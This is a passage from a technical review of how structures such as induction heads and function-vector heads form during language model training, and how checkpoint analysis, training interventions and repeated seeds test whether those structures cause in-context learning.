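Xu's explanation is that finding the earlier occurrence is a step in induction, so these heads had changed function within the same mechanism. The two-head mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described doesn't need a duplicate-token head, so OLMoE may perform part of induction differently.

These results bear on the premise that the early structure still performs the same function at the end of training. All three models had induction heads at both times, so a claim about induction heads in general can remain true even when the heads involved change, but a claim about particular heads may not. Three of Pythia's five early heads had no measurable role in induction by the end, so a researcher who had identified them as the final model's mechanism would have been wrong.

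Attention patterns alone don't show which heads contribute either, since two of OLMoE's heads kept contributing after they lost the pattern. At the final checkpoint, the researcher has to remove the heads that had the pattern earlier as well as those that have it now. Xu studied one training run per model, and which heads drop out probably varies between runs.

### Function-vector heads

The 2022 study measured in-context learning by how much the loss falls as a text goes on. Many researchers instead use the term to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task and then a new case. For example, after "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", the model should answer "Lima". A head that only copies earlier tokens cannot supply this answer, because "Lima" is not in the prompt.

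Function-vector heads are a rival explanation for few-shot learning. Their outputs carry a representation of the task, such as "name the capital", and adding that representation to a model's internal activity can make the model perform the task without examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

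They scored induction in the usual way, on repeated random tokens. To calculate a head's function-vector score, they:

1. averaged the head's output over normal prompts for a task, each with ten examples;
2. shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task;
3. replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average, and measured how much this helped the model to produce the right answer.

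In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, they overlapped by 5–15%. The scores were still correlated. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked in the same range on function-vector score.

This correlation can make a simple removal test misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they removed random heads. But some of the removed heads were also function-vector heads, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads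 while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had similar effects.

The 2022 measure gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the gain from context more than removing function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head had no more effect than removing random heads. This seems to conflict with the large effect in the 2022 attention-only models, but Yin and Steinhardt's models have MLP layers, and their test did not remove heads that play both roles.

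*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) found the same split in three newer models: an ordinary transformer with 3 billion parameters, a model that started with four layers and grew by copying them, and a model that applied some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads harmed few-shot learning more, and removing induction heads harmed the 2022 score more.

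Their results also help explain why the two measures disagree. Removing function-vector heads increased the loss, but the increase soon levelled off over the course of the text, while the increase from removing induction heads kept growing. The 2022 score is the difference between the losses at the 50th and 500th tokens, so it doesn't change if a removal adds 0.3 nats at both. In the ordinary transformer, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads even for tokens late in the text, but the score still gave more weight to induction heads.

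The balance also depends on the architecture. The grown and looped models relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, so a result from one type of model may not hold for another.

#### What timing would have suggested

Yin and Steinhardt tracked induction heads and function-vector heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when induction heads appeared, then kept improving gradually for the rest of training.

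A researcher who looked for the structure that emerged at the same time as few-shot learning would have chosen induction heads as the mechanism. They would have dismissed function-vector heads for emerging 15,000 steps too late, although these heads matter more in the finished models. The timing may still be evidence of how the ability began, but it is a poor guide to what sustains the ability later.

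Many of the final function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They offer two explanations:

- **Induction is a stepping stone.** A head first learns induction, which makes the more complex task representation easier to learn, and then gives up the simpler behaviour. This fits the one-way change, but some function-vector heads never had a high induction score.
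- **The heads do both jobs.** A head keeps its induction ability and adds another, so its attention spreads out and its induction score falls. This fits the correlation between the scores. It is harder to reconcile with the damage done by removing function-vector heads whose induction scores were low.

Checkpoints can't distinguish between these explanations. If induction heads help function-vector heads form, preventing induction heads from forming should delay or prevent the formation of function-vector heads. Testing this requires changing the training run.

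Whether the 2022 hypothesis holds depends on what "in-context learning" means. Induction heads remain the better-supported of the two candidates for explaining the loss-based score that Olsson and colleagues used. However, the later evidence does not fit the broader claim that induction heads are the main mechanism of few-shot learning in trained models.

### How gradual parts can produce a sharp change

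A structure that formed gradually may still contribute to an ability that appeared suddenly, so it can be a mistake to reject the structure for that difference. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) shows why. When an ability needs several parts at once, its strength can behave like the product of the parts' strengths.

In a simplified version of their example, a model has three adjustable numbers, a, b and c, and must learn to make their product equal 1. Its loss is ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent changes a at this rate:

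rate of change of a = bc(1 − abc)

While b and c are small, a hardly moves, because improving it does little to reduce the loss. The same is true of b and c. If all three start at 0.1, they improve very slowly at first and then quickly, all at the same time. If b and c are fixed at 1 from the start, a improves quickly straight away and then slows down:

| | Time for a to rise from 0.1 to 0.5 | Time for a to rise from 0.5 to 0.9 |
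|---|---|---|
| All three learn together | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| Only a learns | 0.6 | 1.6 |

When all three numbers are learned together, their product is only 0.125 after 8.1 units of time, then reaches 0.73 in another 1.4. A plot of the product would look like a phase change, although a plot of any one of the numbers learned alone would not.

Singh and colleagues found the same pattern in a two-layer attention-only transformer. The model saw two images with labels, then one of the images again, and had to give its label. To isolate each part of the induction mechanism, they supplied the other parts in finished form throughout training, a technique they call clamping. This left three parts that each learned more or less smoothly by itself:

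- passing on information about the previous token in the first layer;
- finding the matching position;
- copying the label found there to the output.

Parts that multiply in this way all speed up together, so you cannot tell from their timing which one was holding the others back. Changing the task was more informative. Adding more kinds of image made matching slower to learn, adding more possible labels made copying slower to learn, and either one delayed the whole phase change.

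Networks with only one working head in the second layer still went through a phase change in these experiments, so the sharp change must arise within a single induction mechanism. It does not depend on many heads acting together, as Barez and colleagues suggest, and adding up several gradual curves would not normally make a sharp one.

Some structures may still form abruptly. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) analyses a copying task mathematically and finds that copying appears in a single jump with softmax attention, the standard form. With a simplified, linear form of attention, copying grows gradually after a stage in which the model only pools information from the context.

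### How a smooth loss can hide sudden changes

The opposite problem arises when a model learns many things suddenly but at different times. Suppose it learns 100 skills, each of which suddenly cuts the average loss by 0.01 nats. If these drops are spread evenly over training, the loss falls by 1 nat along what looks like a smooth line.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to find such changes. It splits the loss in two ways. It follows each example separately, and it divides each movement of the weights into movements along a set of chosen directions. The effect of one direction on one example is roughly:

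change in loss = slope of the example's loss in that direction × distance the weights moved in that direction

The method corrects for curvature, then groups examples whose loss changed at similar times because of movement in the same direction, on the assumption that these examples depend on the same skill.

One test of POLCA used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the digits of the answers by their ordinary loss curves recovered each digit's position, such as hundreds or thousands, but not carrying, the skill of adding a 1 from the column to the right. At most 51% of the digits in any of these groups involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. Over a third of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the overall loss had levelled off, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves did.

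The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, which forms groups separately for each of up to 50 directions and so has more chances to produce one very pure group. The method also needs very frequent measurements, here every 20 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues have applied it only to small models, the largest a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In that model, it found groups whose members shared a grammatical pattern, and some of these groups improved suddenly while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth.

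Accuracy can hide changes in the same way. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a small transformer to work out from examples which of three tasks it should perform. With one head per layer, it passed through three stages:

| What the model used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 30–40% |
| The question and the labels in the examples | About 75% |
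| Complete examples | 100% |

Each stage had its own attention patterns, which appeared abruptly as accuracy jumped. With several heads per layer, different heads specialised in parallel and accuracy rose much more smoothly, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly.

This weakens any argument that treats the 2022 phase change as a unique event. The phase change is the only part of training where the loss curve is not convex, but a change has to be very large to be visible in that curve. If smaller breakthroughs happen throughout training, almost any window will contain several, and a structure that forms in the same window as an ability will often be unrelated to it.

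### Checks that can separate the candidates

The easiest check is to measure more checkpoints, which may rule out a candidate by showing that it formed after the ability. For Pythia, the existing checkpoints may be enough, as with induction heads and attention sinks. More closely spaced checkpoints won't separate structures that speed up each other's formation, because those structures start forming at the same time.

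Researchers can also remove each candidate at every checkpoint and measure how much of the ability the model loses. This shows whether the ability depends on a candidate from the onset and whether that dependence lasts. As a control, they should remove random heads from the same layers, since some layers matter more than others. If two candidates share heads, they should also test removing only the heads unique to each, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

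Removing one head at a time can miss a head's contribution, because other heads may do the same job. Singh and colleagues' network had eight heads in its second layer. Accuracy was about 98% both when they removed only the strongest head and when they removed the other seven, so either the strongest head or the other seven together could do nearly the whole task. A researcher should therefore remove heads in groups, and also test each candidate with its possible substitutes switched off.

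Another approach is to transfer a candidate structure from a later checkpoint into an earlier one. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* compares the last Pythia checkpoint without an ability with the first that has it. Forcing up to 16 heads in the earlier model to use the later model's attention patterns recovered most of the improvement. On a task that involved repeating a sequence, the model needed both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that copies. These results are good evidence that the missing attention patterns were limiting the earlier model's performance. The measured effect may be somewhat inflated because the main analysis chose and tested the heads on the same prompt.

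Often the most informative check is to find a model that has one candidate structure without the other. OLMo at 52 billion tokens has induction heads and no sinks, so any ability it has at that point cannot depend on sinks. Comparing runs with different random seeds can also help, since an ability can appear at very different times in them, and the timing of one candidate may shift with it while the timing of another does not.

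The ideal model for testing the objection about combining layers can combine layers but has no induction heads. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, so researchers have to block induction heads from forming during training.

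## Changing the training run to test the causal claim

Suppose induction heads and in-context learning both normally appear at step 400, and a researcher changes the training run so that the heads form at step 800. If the heads produce the ability, it should be delayed too. If a common cause produces both, and the change doesn't affect that cause, the ability should still appear at step 400. Repeating the unmodified run cannot distinguish these explanations.

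A training-time intervention therefore gives stronger evidence than observation, provided that it changes the structure and little else. This condition is hard to meet, and most doubts about the experiments below are about whether they meet it.

### How blocking a structure differs from removing it

Removing a part from a finished network puts the rest of it in unfamiliar conditions. Removal also can't show whether the network needed the part while it was learning, as Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*.

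Blocking the structure from the start of training tests that, and it gives the network time to adapt. The two tests can disagree, and each combination of results has a different meaning:

| | Removing it at the end harms the ability | Removing it at the end makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Blocking it in training prevents the ability** | The network needs it to develop the ability and still uses it | The network needs it early and later stops using it |
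| **Blocking it in training makes no difference** | The normal network uses it, but training can produce the ability another way | There is no sign that the ability depends on it |

The class-selective neurons in image classifiers are close to the case of a structure that matters early and then stops mattering.

### Forked runs

In a forked run, a researcher continues training twice from the same checkpoint and changes one factor in one branch. The branches share a history, so earlier differences in data or chance cannot explain why they diverge. They should also start with the same optimizer state and receive the same data in the same order.

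To test induction heads in Pythia, for example, a researcher could fork the run at step 256, before the predicted onset at about step 390, and block the heads in one branch. Forking at step 5,000 would instead test whether an established ability survives once the heads are blocked. In either case, rounding differences would make the two branches drift apart even if their settings were identical. A third branch that repeats the control with a trivial change, such as a different grouping of the gradients, shows how much of the difference is drift.

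Most of the experiments below change training from step 0 and keep the change in place throughout. Chen and colleagues came closest to forking a run partway through training when they suppressed a structure and then lifted the suppression at a chosen step.

### Making induction heads easier to form

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture of their small models so that a single layer could perform induction. An attention head gives each position a key, a list of numbers that describes it, and attends to positions whose keys match a query computed from the current token. In an ordinary one-layer transformer, the key at "Curie" carries no information about the "Marie" before it. Smeared keys mix in the key of the previous token:

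new kⱼ = s × kⱼ + (1 − s) × kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key at position j, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns during training. If s is 1, the head is ordinary. If s is 0, the key at "Curie" is the one computed for "Marie", so a later "Marie" can match it directly.

If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper ones might do so earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the gain from context should come early and the rest at the usual time.

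The results fit the first version. The one-layer model went through the phase change and learned to use context, while an ordinary one-layer model trained in the same way did neither. The two-layer model went through the phase change earlier than its ordinary counterpart. Olsson and colleagues show this shift only in plots and don't give its size. Their main text also mentions larger models, but their technical notes list smeared-key models with only one and two layers.

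This is good evidence against one form of the objection about combining layers. The one-layer model gains a lot from context without a second attention layer, so a large gain does not require one attention layer to use another's output. In an ordinary deep model, however, learning to combine layers could still produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

Smeared keys also give information about the previous token directly to mechanisms other than induction. For example, a head could use them to find whatever followed "Mrs" or an opening bracket. Olsson and colleagues rate the experiment as medium-strength evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. They conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain from context, which leaves open the possibility that bigger models also use other mechanisms.

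### Promoting and suppressing attention to grammar

Chen and colleagues studied BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. During training, some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. It appeared abruptly in their runs, and soon afterwards the models improved abruptly on BLiMP, a test of 67,000 sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. For example, the model should score "These patients do respect themselves" higher than the same sentence ending in "himself".

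To test whether the structure caused the improvement, they added a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (sum of γ over all grammatically linked pairs of words)

For each pair, γ is the strongest attention that any head pays from one word to the other, plus the strongest in the opposite direction. A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative λ rewards it. They trained three seeds with each setting, and measured the results after 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens:

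| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy | Score on GLUE, a set of language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability is too strong. Guessing would score 50% on BLiMP, and the suppressed model kept about 70% of the ordinary model's margin over guessing. They acknowledge that the model eventually learns other ways to represent some of the grammar. The seven-point drop is also only about twice its standard error.

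The promoted model makes it less likely that the penalty lowered the grammar score simply by making the model worse overall. Its loss was much higher than the suppressed model's, yet its grammar score did not fall. Strengthening the structure beyond its normal level did not raise the score either.

The timing is more convincing evidence. When Chen and colleagues lifted the suppression at different steps, the onset of the structure shifted, and the models' grammar consistently improved after that onset. Across 25 ordinary BERT models with different seeds, the strength of the structure did not correlate with the models' abilities, so a researcher who had only those finished models might have dismissed the structure.

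The penalty may still affect more than grammar. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so suppressing attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the cause could be something closely associated with syntactic attention.

The timing of the intervention also mattered in their experiment. With syntactic attention suppressed, the model developed another way of predicting words at about step 6,000. Lifting the suppression before then let the structure form, and a brief suppression made it form earlier. Lifting it much later did not bring back the usual sharp rise. Lifting it during the transition, at around step 6,000, produced the worst models. If a researcher had tried only that step, the harm would have looked like a general effect of suppression. The learning rate was still rising then because the warmup lasted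 10,000 steps, so these timings may depend on the learning-rate schedule.

### Isolating the parts of an induction head

Another kind of intervention supplies part of a mechanism from the start to see whether the rest then forms more quickly. Singh and colleagues did this in their clamping experiments, using a network with one active head in its second layer. Supplying different parts had very different effects:

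| Part supplied from the start | Effect on the phase change |
|---|---|
| None | It lasted about 200,000 training iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Its shape was similar |
| The whole first layer | It lasted about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | After a short plateau, it lasted about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | The loss fell almost smoothly |
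| The first layer and matching | The loss fell smoothly |

Researchers often track attention to the previous token as a sign that an induction head is forming. Supplying a perfect version of this attention pattern hardly affected the phase change, so slow learning of the pattern cannot by itself explain the delay.

The supplied first layer was also easier to use than a learned one. A normal network adds information about the previous token to information about the current one, whereas Singh and colleagues kept the two separate. Some of the speed-up may come from this separation.

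Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) isolated the mechanism further in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. Their simplified two-layer transformer reads a list of labeled items, then has to give the label for one of them. If each item is a list of D numbers, the model has 28D² weights, or 114,688 when D is 64.

They proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the model. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every step uses the average over all possible data, and that the data favours no particular direction. In an ordinary training run, three of the 19 quantities grew much larger than the rest:

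- one makes each label attend to the item before it;
- one makes the final item attend to the label whose item matches;
- one sends that label to the output.

Together, these three quantities make up an induction head. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three and switched off the other 16, the head still formed, slightly sooner than before, so it didn't need any other part of this model to develop.

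Both experiments used tasks that a model can solve only by using the context. The experiments therefore explain how an induction head forms, but they don't test whether such heads produce most in-context learning in language models.

Findings about timing from simplified tasks may not transfer to real language models either. Muşat and colleagues proved that, in their simplified task, the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time. For real language models, the formula fitted by Aoyama and colleagues predicts that doubling the text length cuts the number of training steps before induction heads form by about a third. The results probably differ because a longer list in the simplified task adds more wrong answers but still trains the model on only one prediction, while a longer text contains more repeated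 phrases to learn from.

### Training a language model without rewarding copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test so far of the 2022 hypothesis. It introduces Hapax, a training method that removes the reward for induction but leaves the text and architecture unchanged. If "Marie Curie" has already appeared in a text, the loss no longer includes the prediction of "Curie" after a later "Marie", although the model still receives both words as input.

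They trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the Pile, using Pythia's settings and the same starting weights. They trained each model on 41.7 billion tokens over 19,900 steps. In the Hapax run, 31.7% of the tokens did not count towards the loss.

Hapax greatly weakened induction without eliminating it. At the end of training, accuracy at continuing repeated random sequences was 66% lower than in the ordinary model. At some point in training, twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads put over 80% of their attention on the token that induction would copy, compared with one head in the Hapax model, which developed gradually over 1,800 steps. Of the ten Hapax heads that attended most strongly to this token, six made the model less likely to predict it next.

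Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 few-shot tasks, such as naming capitals or translating words, with five examples in each prompt. In principle, these tasks require the model to produce an answer that isn't in the prompt. In practice, some have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples. The researchers therefore tested each model again with the right answer excluded from the examples:

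| Tasks | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| All 34, normal prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| All 34, right answer excluded from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| Four tasks on word forms and meanings, normal prompts | 30.3% | 39.8% |
| Eight translation tasks, normal prompts | 4.3% | 6.1% |

The Hapax model's lead when the right answer is excluded from the examples is partly misleading. On a sentiment-labelling task, the exclusion cut the ordinary model's accuracy from 64.6% to 2.7% and raised the Hapax model's from 17.4% to 36.8%. The ordinary model tends to repeat labels it has seen in the examples, while Hapax training encourages a model to avoid repetition. The exclusion therefore favours the Hapax model regardless of which model is better at judging sentiment.

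The tasks on word forms and translation are a fairer comparison, because their answers rarely repeat and the exclusion hardly changed the scores. The Hapax model did better on both groups of tasks. A pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. On normal prompts, the larger Hapax model scored 25.2% and the larger ordinary model scored 23.0%.

The timing also counts against a close link between the phase change and this kind of few-shot learning. In two more pairs of runs with different seeds, the ordinary models' gain from context peaked at 0.45 nats at step 1,600. With the right answer excluded, few-shot accuracy stayed below 3% in both the ordinary and the Hapax models until step 3,000, then rose in both, even though the Hapax models had not gone through the usual phase change.

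Function-vector heads still formed in the Hapax model and still mattered for few-shot learning, so they can form without a full set of strong induction heads. The weaker induction that remained might have helped them form, though.

The result was the opposite on the measure that Olsson and colleagues used. In the two further pairs of runs, the Hapax models' gain from context stayed near zero through step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. Part of this result follows from the design, because the measure includes the repeated tokens that Hapax gives the model no reason to predict. When Şahin and colleagues measured the gain only on tokens that copying could not predict, the Hapax model did at least as well as the ordinary one. The sudden rise in the 2022 score therefore seems to come mostly from copying, and is weak evidence of when a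 model learns to perform new tasks from examples.

A stricter version of Hapax also ignored near-matches, such as the same word with and without a space before it. It reduced copying by 89%, but average accuracy on the 34 tasks fell to 10.9% with normal prompts. The loss of induction could explain the drop, but so could the reduced training, since 52.5% of the tokens no longer counted. The strict model still named capitals about as well as the ordinary one (29.1% against 29.6%), so at least some few-shot learning survives with very little copying.

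### When training finds another route

Before settling on Hapax, Şahin and colleagues tried to block induction heads more directly. They first penalized the attention pattern typical of induction, measured on random sequences. The model learned to avoid the pattern on those sequences but kept using it in ordinary text.

They then measured the penalty on the training text itself. This did reduce the pattern, but the model could still copy random sequences because its heads had learned to get the information from a neighbouring position, which the penalty did not cover. A researcher who checked only the attention scores would have concluded that the model could copy without induction, when it had learned a slightly different form of induction.

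In a third attempt, they reset any head to random weights once its induction score passed 0.3. A model with 160 million parameters then developed about three times as many induction heads as normal. When they also reset those heads' optimizer state, training stalled and every head's induction score rose. The models kept developing ways to copy as long as copying helped predict the training text.

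Even under Hapax, some of the attention pattern may come from the starting weights. Şahin and colleagues took an early layer's output, which included information about previous tokens, from the ordinary model at step 5,000 and inserted it into the untrained model. The highest induction score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest induction heads at the end of training. Tracking the previous token also helps with other tasks, such as joining pieces of words, so some induction-like attention could appear without any reward for copying.

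If an ability still develops when a structure is blocked during training, this shows only that the structure was not required in that run, because another may have taken its place. When Singh and colleagues trained their network with only one of its eight second-layer heads active, any of the eight could learn the task, usually somewhat later. Blocking the strongest head would therefore leave the ability intact, even though that head contributes most in a normal run. To find out whether a normally trained model relies on a structure, a researcher still has to remove it from that model.

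### Controls and costs

A good control disturbs training as much as the intervention does without affecting the intervention's target. Şahin and colleagues trained a third model, ignoring as many tokens as in Hapax but choosing them at random. At step 5,000, it continued random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. Having fewer tokens to learn from therefore does not explain the drop in copying. They stopped this control at step 5,000 to save compute, so it can't show how having fewer tokens affected few-shot learning by the end of training.

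A similar control for Chen and colleagues' experiment would penalize attention between random pairs of words the same distance apart as the grammatical pairs. A researcher could also train a one-layer model with smeared keys but, as in Hapax, no reward for copying. If the model still predicted non-repeated tokens much better late in a text, previous-token information would be helping in ways other than induction.

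The researcher also has to check both the model's behaviour and its attention patterns to confirm that the intervention worked, and test some unrelated abilities to detect general damage. Making the structure form both earlier and later is more informative than blocking it, because general damage might delay an ability but is unlikely to make it appear sooner. Şahin and colleagues cite work by Wang and Murfet, who changed how much individual tokens counted towards the loss of a 3-million-parameter model and could hasten, delay or prevent induction.

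These experiments take far more compute than measuring existing checkpoints. Each of Şahin and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs took 576 GPU-hours, and each 2.8-billion-parameter run took 1,344. Training an ordinary model, a blocked model and a random control, each with three seeds, would take about 5,200 GPU-hours at the smaller size. Stopping all nine runs at step 5,000 would reduce this to about 1,300, which is enough to study the early events but not the finished models.

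Forking saves more compute when the event comes later in training, because the branches share more of the run. If an ability appears after step 16,000 of a 19,900-step run, each branch from that step takes about 113 GPU-hours instead of the 576 for a full run.

The last column below gives the rival explanation that each experiment makes unlikely, assuming that the intervention had no important side effects:

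| Experiment | What changed | What moved | What stayed | Rival explanation excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smeared keys (Olsson and colleagues) | Each key included the previous token's key | The phase change appeared with one layer and came earlier with two | The ordinary one-layer model had no phase change | A large gain from context requires combining attention layers |
| Syntactic attention (Chen and colleagues) | A penalty or reward for attention between grammatically linked words | Suppression lowered the grammar score, and the structure's onset moved when suppression ended | Grammar still improved only after the structure formed; promotion left the score unchanged | The structure is a by-product with no effect on grammar |
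| Clamping (Singh and colleagues) | Finished parts of the induction mechanism supplied from the start | The phase change became shorter or disappeared | It kept its shape when only previous-token attention was supplied | Slow learning of previous-token attention alone causes the delay |
| Three quantities (Muşat and colleagues) | Training limited to three of 19 quantities | The induction head formed slightly sooner | The same mechanism formed | The head needs help from other parts of this model |
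| Hapax (Şahin and colleagues) | No reward for tokens that induction could predict | Copying fell, and the 2022 measure of in-context learning no longer rose | Few-shot learning and function-vector heads | Few-shot learning requires the induction phase change |

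## Repeating the observation across seeds, sizes and datasets

Several of the results above come from one training run per model, and a second run might have turned out differently. Repetition helps only against explanations that depend on something the researcher changed between runs, since anything that stayed the same could still be the cause of what the runs have in common.

### What each kind of repetition rules out

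| What changes between runs | Explanation it tests | What the runs usually still share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | An accident of one set of starting weights | Text, schedule, architecture |
| Order of the text | One batch of text triggered the event | Dataset, schedule, architecture |
| Dataset | Something peculiar to one collection of text | Schedule, architecture |
| Model size | A quirk of one scale | Text, its order, length of the warmup |

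Some training effects appear only at certain model sizes. In repeated runs of five small Pythia models, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy dropped somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all but the largest, which has 410 million parameters. A researcher who had trained only the smaller models might have mistaken the drop for a general feature of training.

The number of seeds matters too. If an event occurs in all of n independent runs, the highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

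1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a result appears in every run, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 63% for three independent runs, 26% for ten and 8% for 34. Three seeds are enough to show that a result was not a one-off, but they provide little information about how often it fails.

### Why many models can amount to little evidence

Olsson and colleagues argue that two sharp changes would be very unlikely to coincide by chance in so many models, which is true if the models are independent. Suppose an unrelated structure has a 1-in-14 chance of forming in the same interval between checkpoints as the ability. In three independent models, the chance that all three match is 1/14³, or 0.04%. But if a shared condition sets the timing in all three, they match or miss together, and the chance is still 1/14, or 7%.

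The 2022 study covers 34 models with one run each, but only three datasets. One set of small models was trained on a mixture of web pages, books and code, the full-scale models on an improved version of roughly the same mixture, and another set of small models only on internet books. All models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, so the 34 models cover only three orderings.

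A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. If shared conditions give the onsets in any two runs a correlation of ρ, then n runs are worth this many independent ones for estimating when the event typically happens:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 34 runs, the result is 7.9 if ρ is 0.1 and 1.9 if ρ is 0.5. Adding more models of the same kind can never raise it above 1/ρ. Nobody has measured ρ for the 2022 models, so these figures are only illustrations.

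If models are trained on the same text in the same order, a single batch could cause an event to occur at the same point in all of them. For example, a batch with an unusual number of repeated passages could teach them to copy. A researcher can test this by shuffling the text and training again. If the batch caused the event, the event will move with it. The models trained on books already make this explanation unlikely for induction heads.

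Pythia's models of different sizes were all trained on the same text at each step, so a difference between them can't be due to the text. This makes the shared order a useful control for studying size, but it weakens any argument that relies on similar timing across sizes.

Two outside researchers contributed replications to the 2022 paper. Adam Scherlis reported that his colleagues at Redwood Research reliably found induction heads in two-layer attention-only transformers, and Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Neither reported when the heads formed, so they replicated the finding that induction heads exist, but not the finding that the heads appear at the same time as the ability.

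### Fifty runs of Pythia

PolyPythias has 50 training runs, including the five original ones, with ten at each model size. The seed changes both the starting weights and the order of the training text, so a result that holds across seeds is unlikely to depend on a particular choice of either.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that training followed much the same course in nearly all of the models. Accuracy began to improve at around step 1,000. Information about grammar and meaning became much easier to read from the models' internal activity until about step 10,000, after which this measure mostly levelled off. Between model sizes, these internal measures had average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99. Those correlations are weaker evidence of similarity than they look, because any two curves that change quickly and then level off will correlate strongly.

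Accuracy was also measured at too few checkpoints to show whether the onset varied between seeds. The checkpoints tested after step 512 were steps 1,000, 3,000 and 13,000, so a run that began to improve at step 1,100 would look the same as one that began at step 2,900.

At all five model sizes, the internal representations changed fastest at around step 2,000, shortly after the warmup ended, and the rate of change then fell roughly in line with the learning rate. This could be an artifact of the learning rate schedule. Repeating the result across runs does not rule that out, because every run had the same warmup.

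Runs with similar average results can still differ on individual examples. On multiple-choice science questions, runs of the same size reached similar accuracy but often chose different answers. Their agreement settled at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Two of the 50 runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were outliers. Their loss spiked, their accuracy dropped suddenly, and they finished training more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Van der Wal and colleagues divided each run into phases with the kind of statistical model that Hu and colleagues had used. The other 48 runs passed through the phases in order. The two outliers entered one phase too early, skipped the next and later returned to an earlier one, and these departures began long before their accuracy dropped.

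If these ten runs are typical, someone who trains a single 410-million-parameter model has a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier. But the outliers may be more useful than the normal runs for testing a mechanism. If an ability collapses in an outlier while its supposed mechanism stays intact, the mechanism is not sufficient for the ability.

PolyPythias leaves open whether induction heads and in-context learning vary together across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues note that step 1,000 is close to the start of the 2022 window, but they did not measure induction heads in each run. They also warn that early changes may be too consistent across runs to reveal such links. At 160 million parameters, the first phase change came at step 2,000 in every run. If neither event varies, comparing runs cannot show whether one follows the other, so they suggest intervening in training instead.

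### Attention heads and human reading times

People tend to read unexpected words more slowly, so researchers can compare a language model's predictions with human reading times. They calculate each word's surprisal, which is the model's loss on that word, and measure how much adding surprisal improves a prediction of reading time from the word's length and frequency. As a model trains, this improvement grows at first and then often shrinks, even though the model keeps getting better at predicting text.

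Oh and Schuler found that surprisal from Pythia models of every size best predicted human reading times after about 2 billion training tokens. The Pythia models all have the same batch size, so this result could not show whether the timing holds at other batch sizes. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, trained small GPT-2-style models with much smaller batches, and the best fit came much earlier. They proposed that this fit peaks when attention heads specialise.

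They dated specialisation in two ways, by when heads began to follow grammatical relations and by when induction heads formed. In each case they took the first checkpoint at which a score passed a threshold. The table gives the correlation between each date and the date of the peak, for four collections of reading times:

| Reading times | Grammatical heads | Induction heads |
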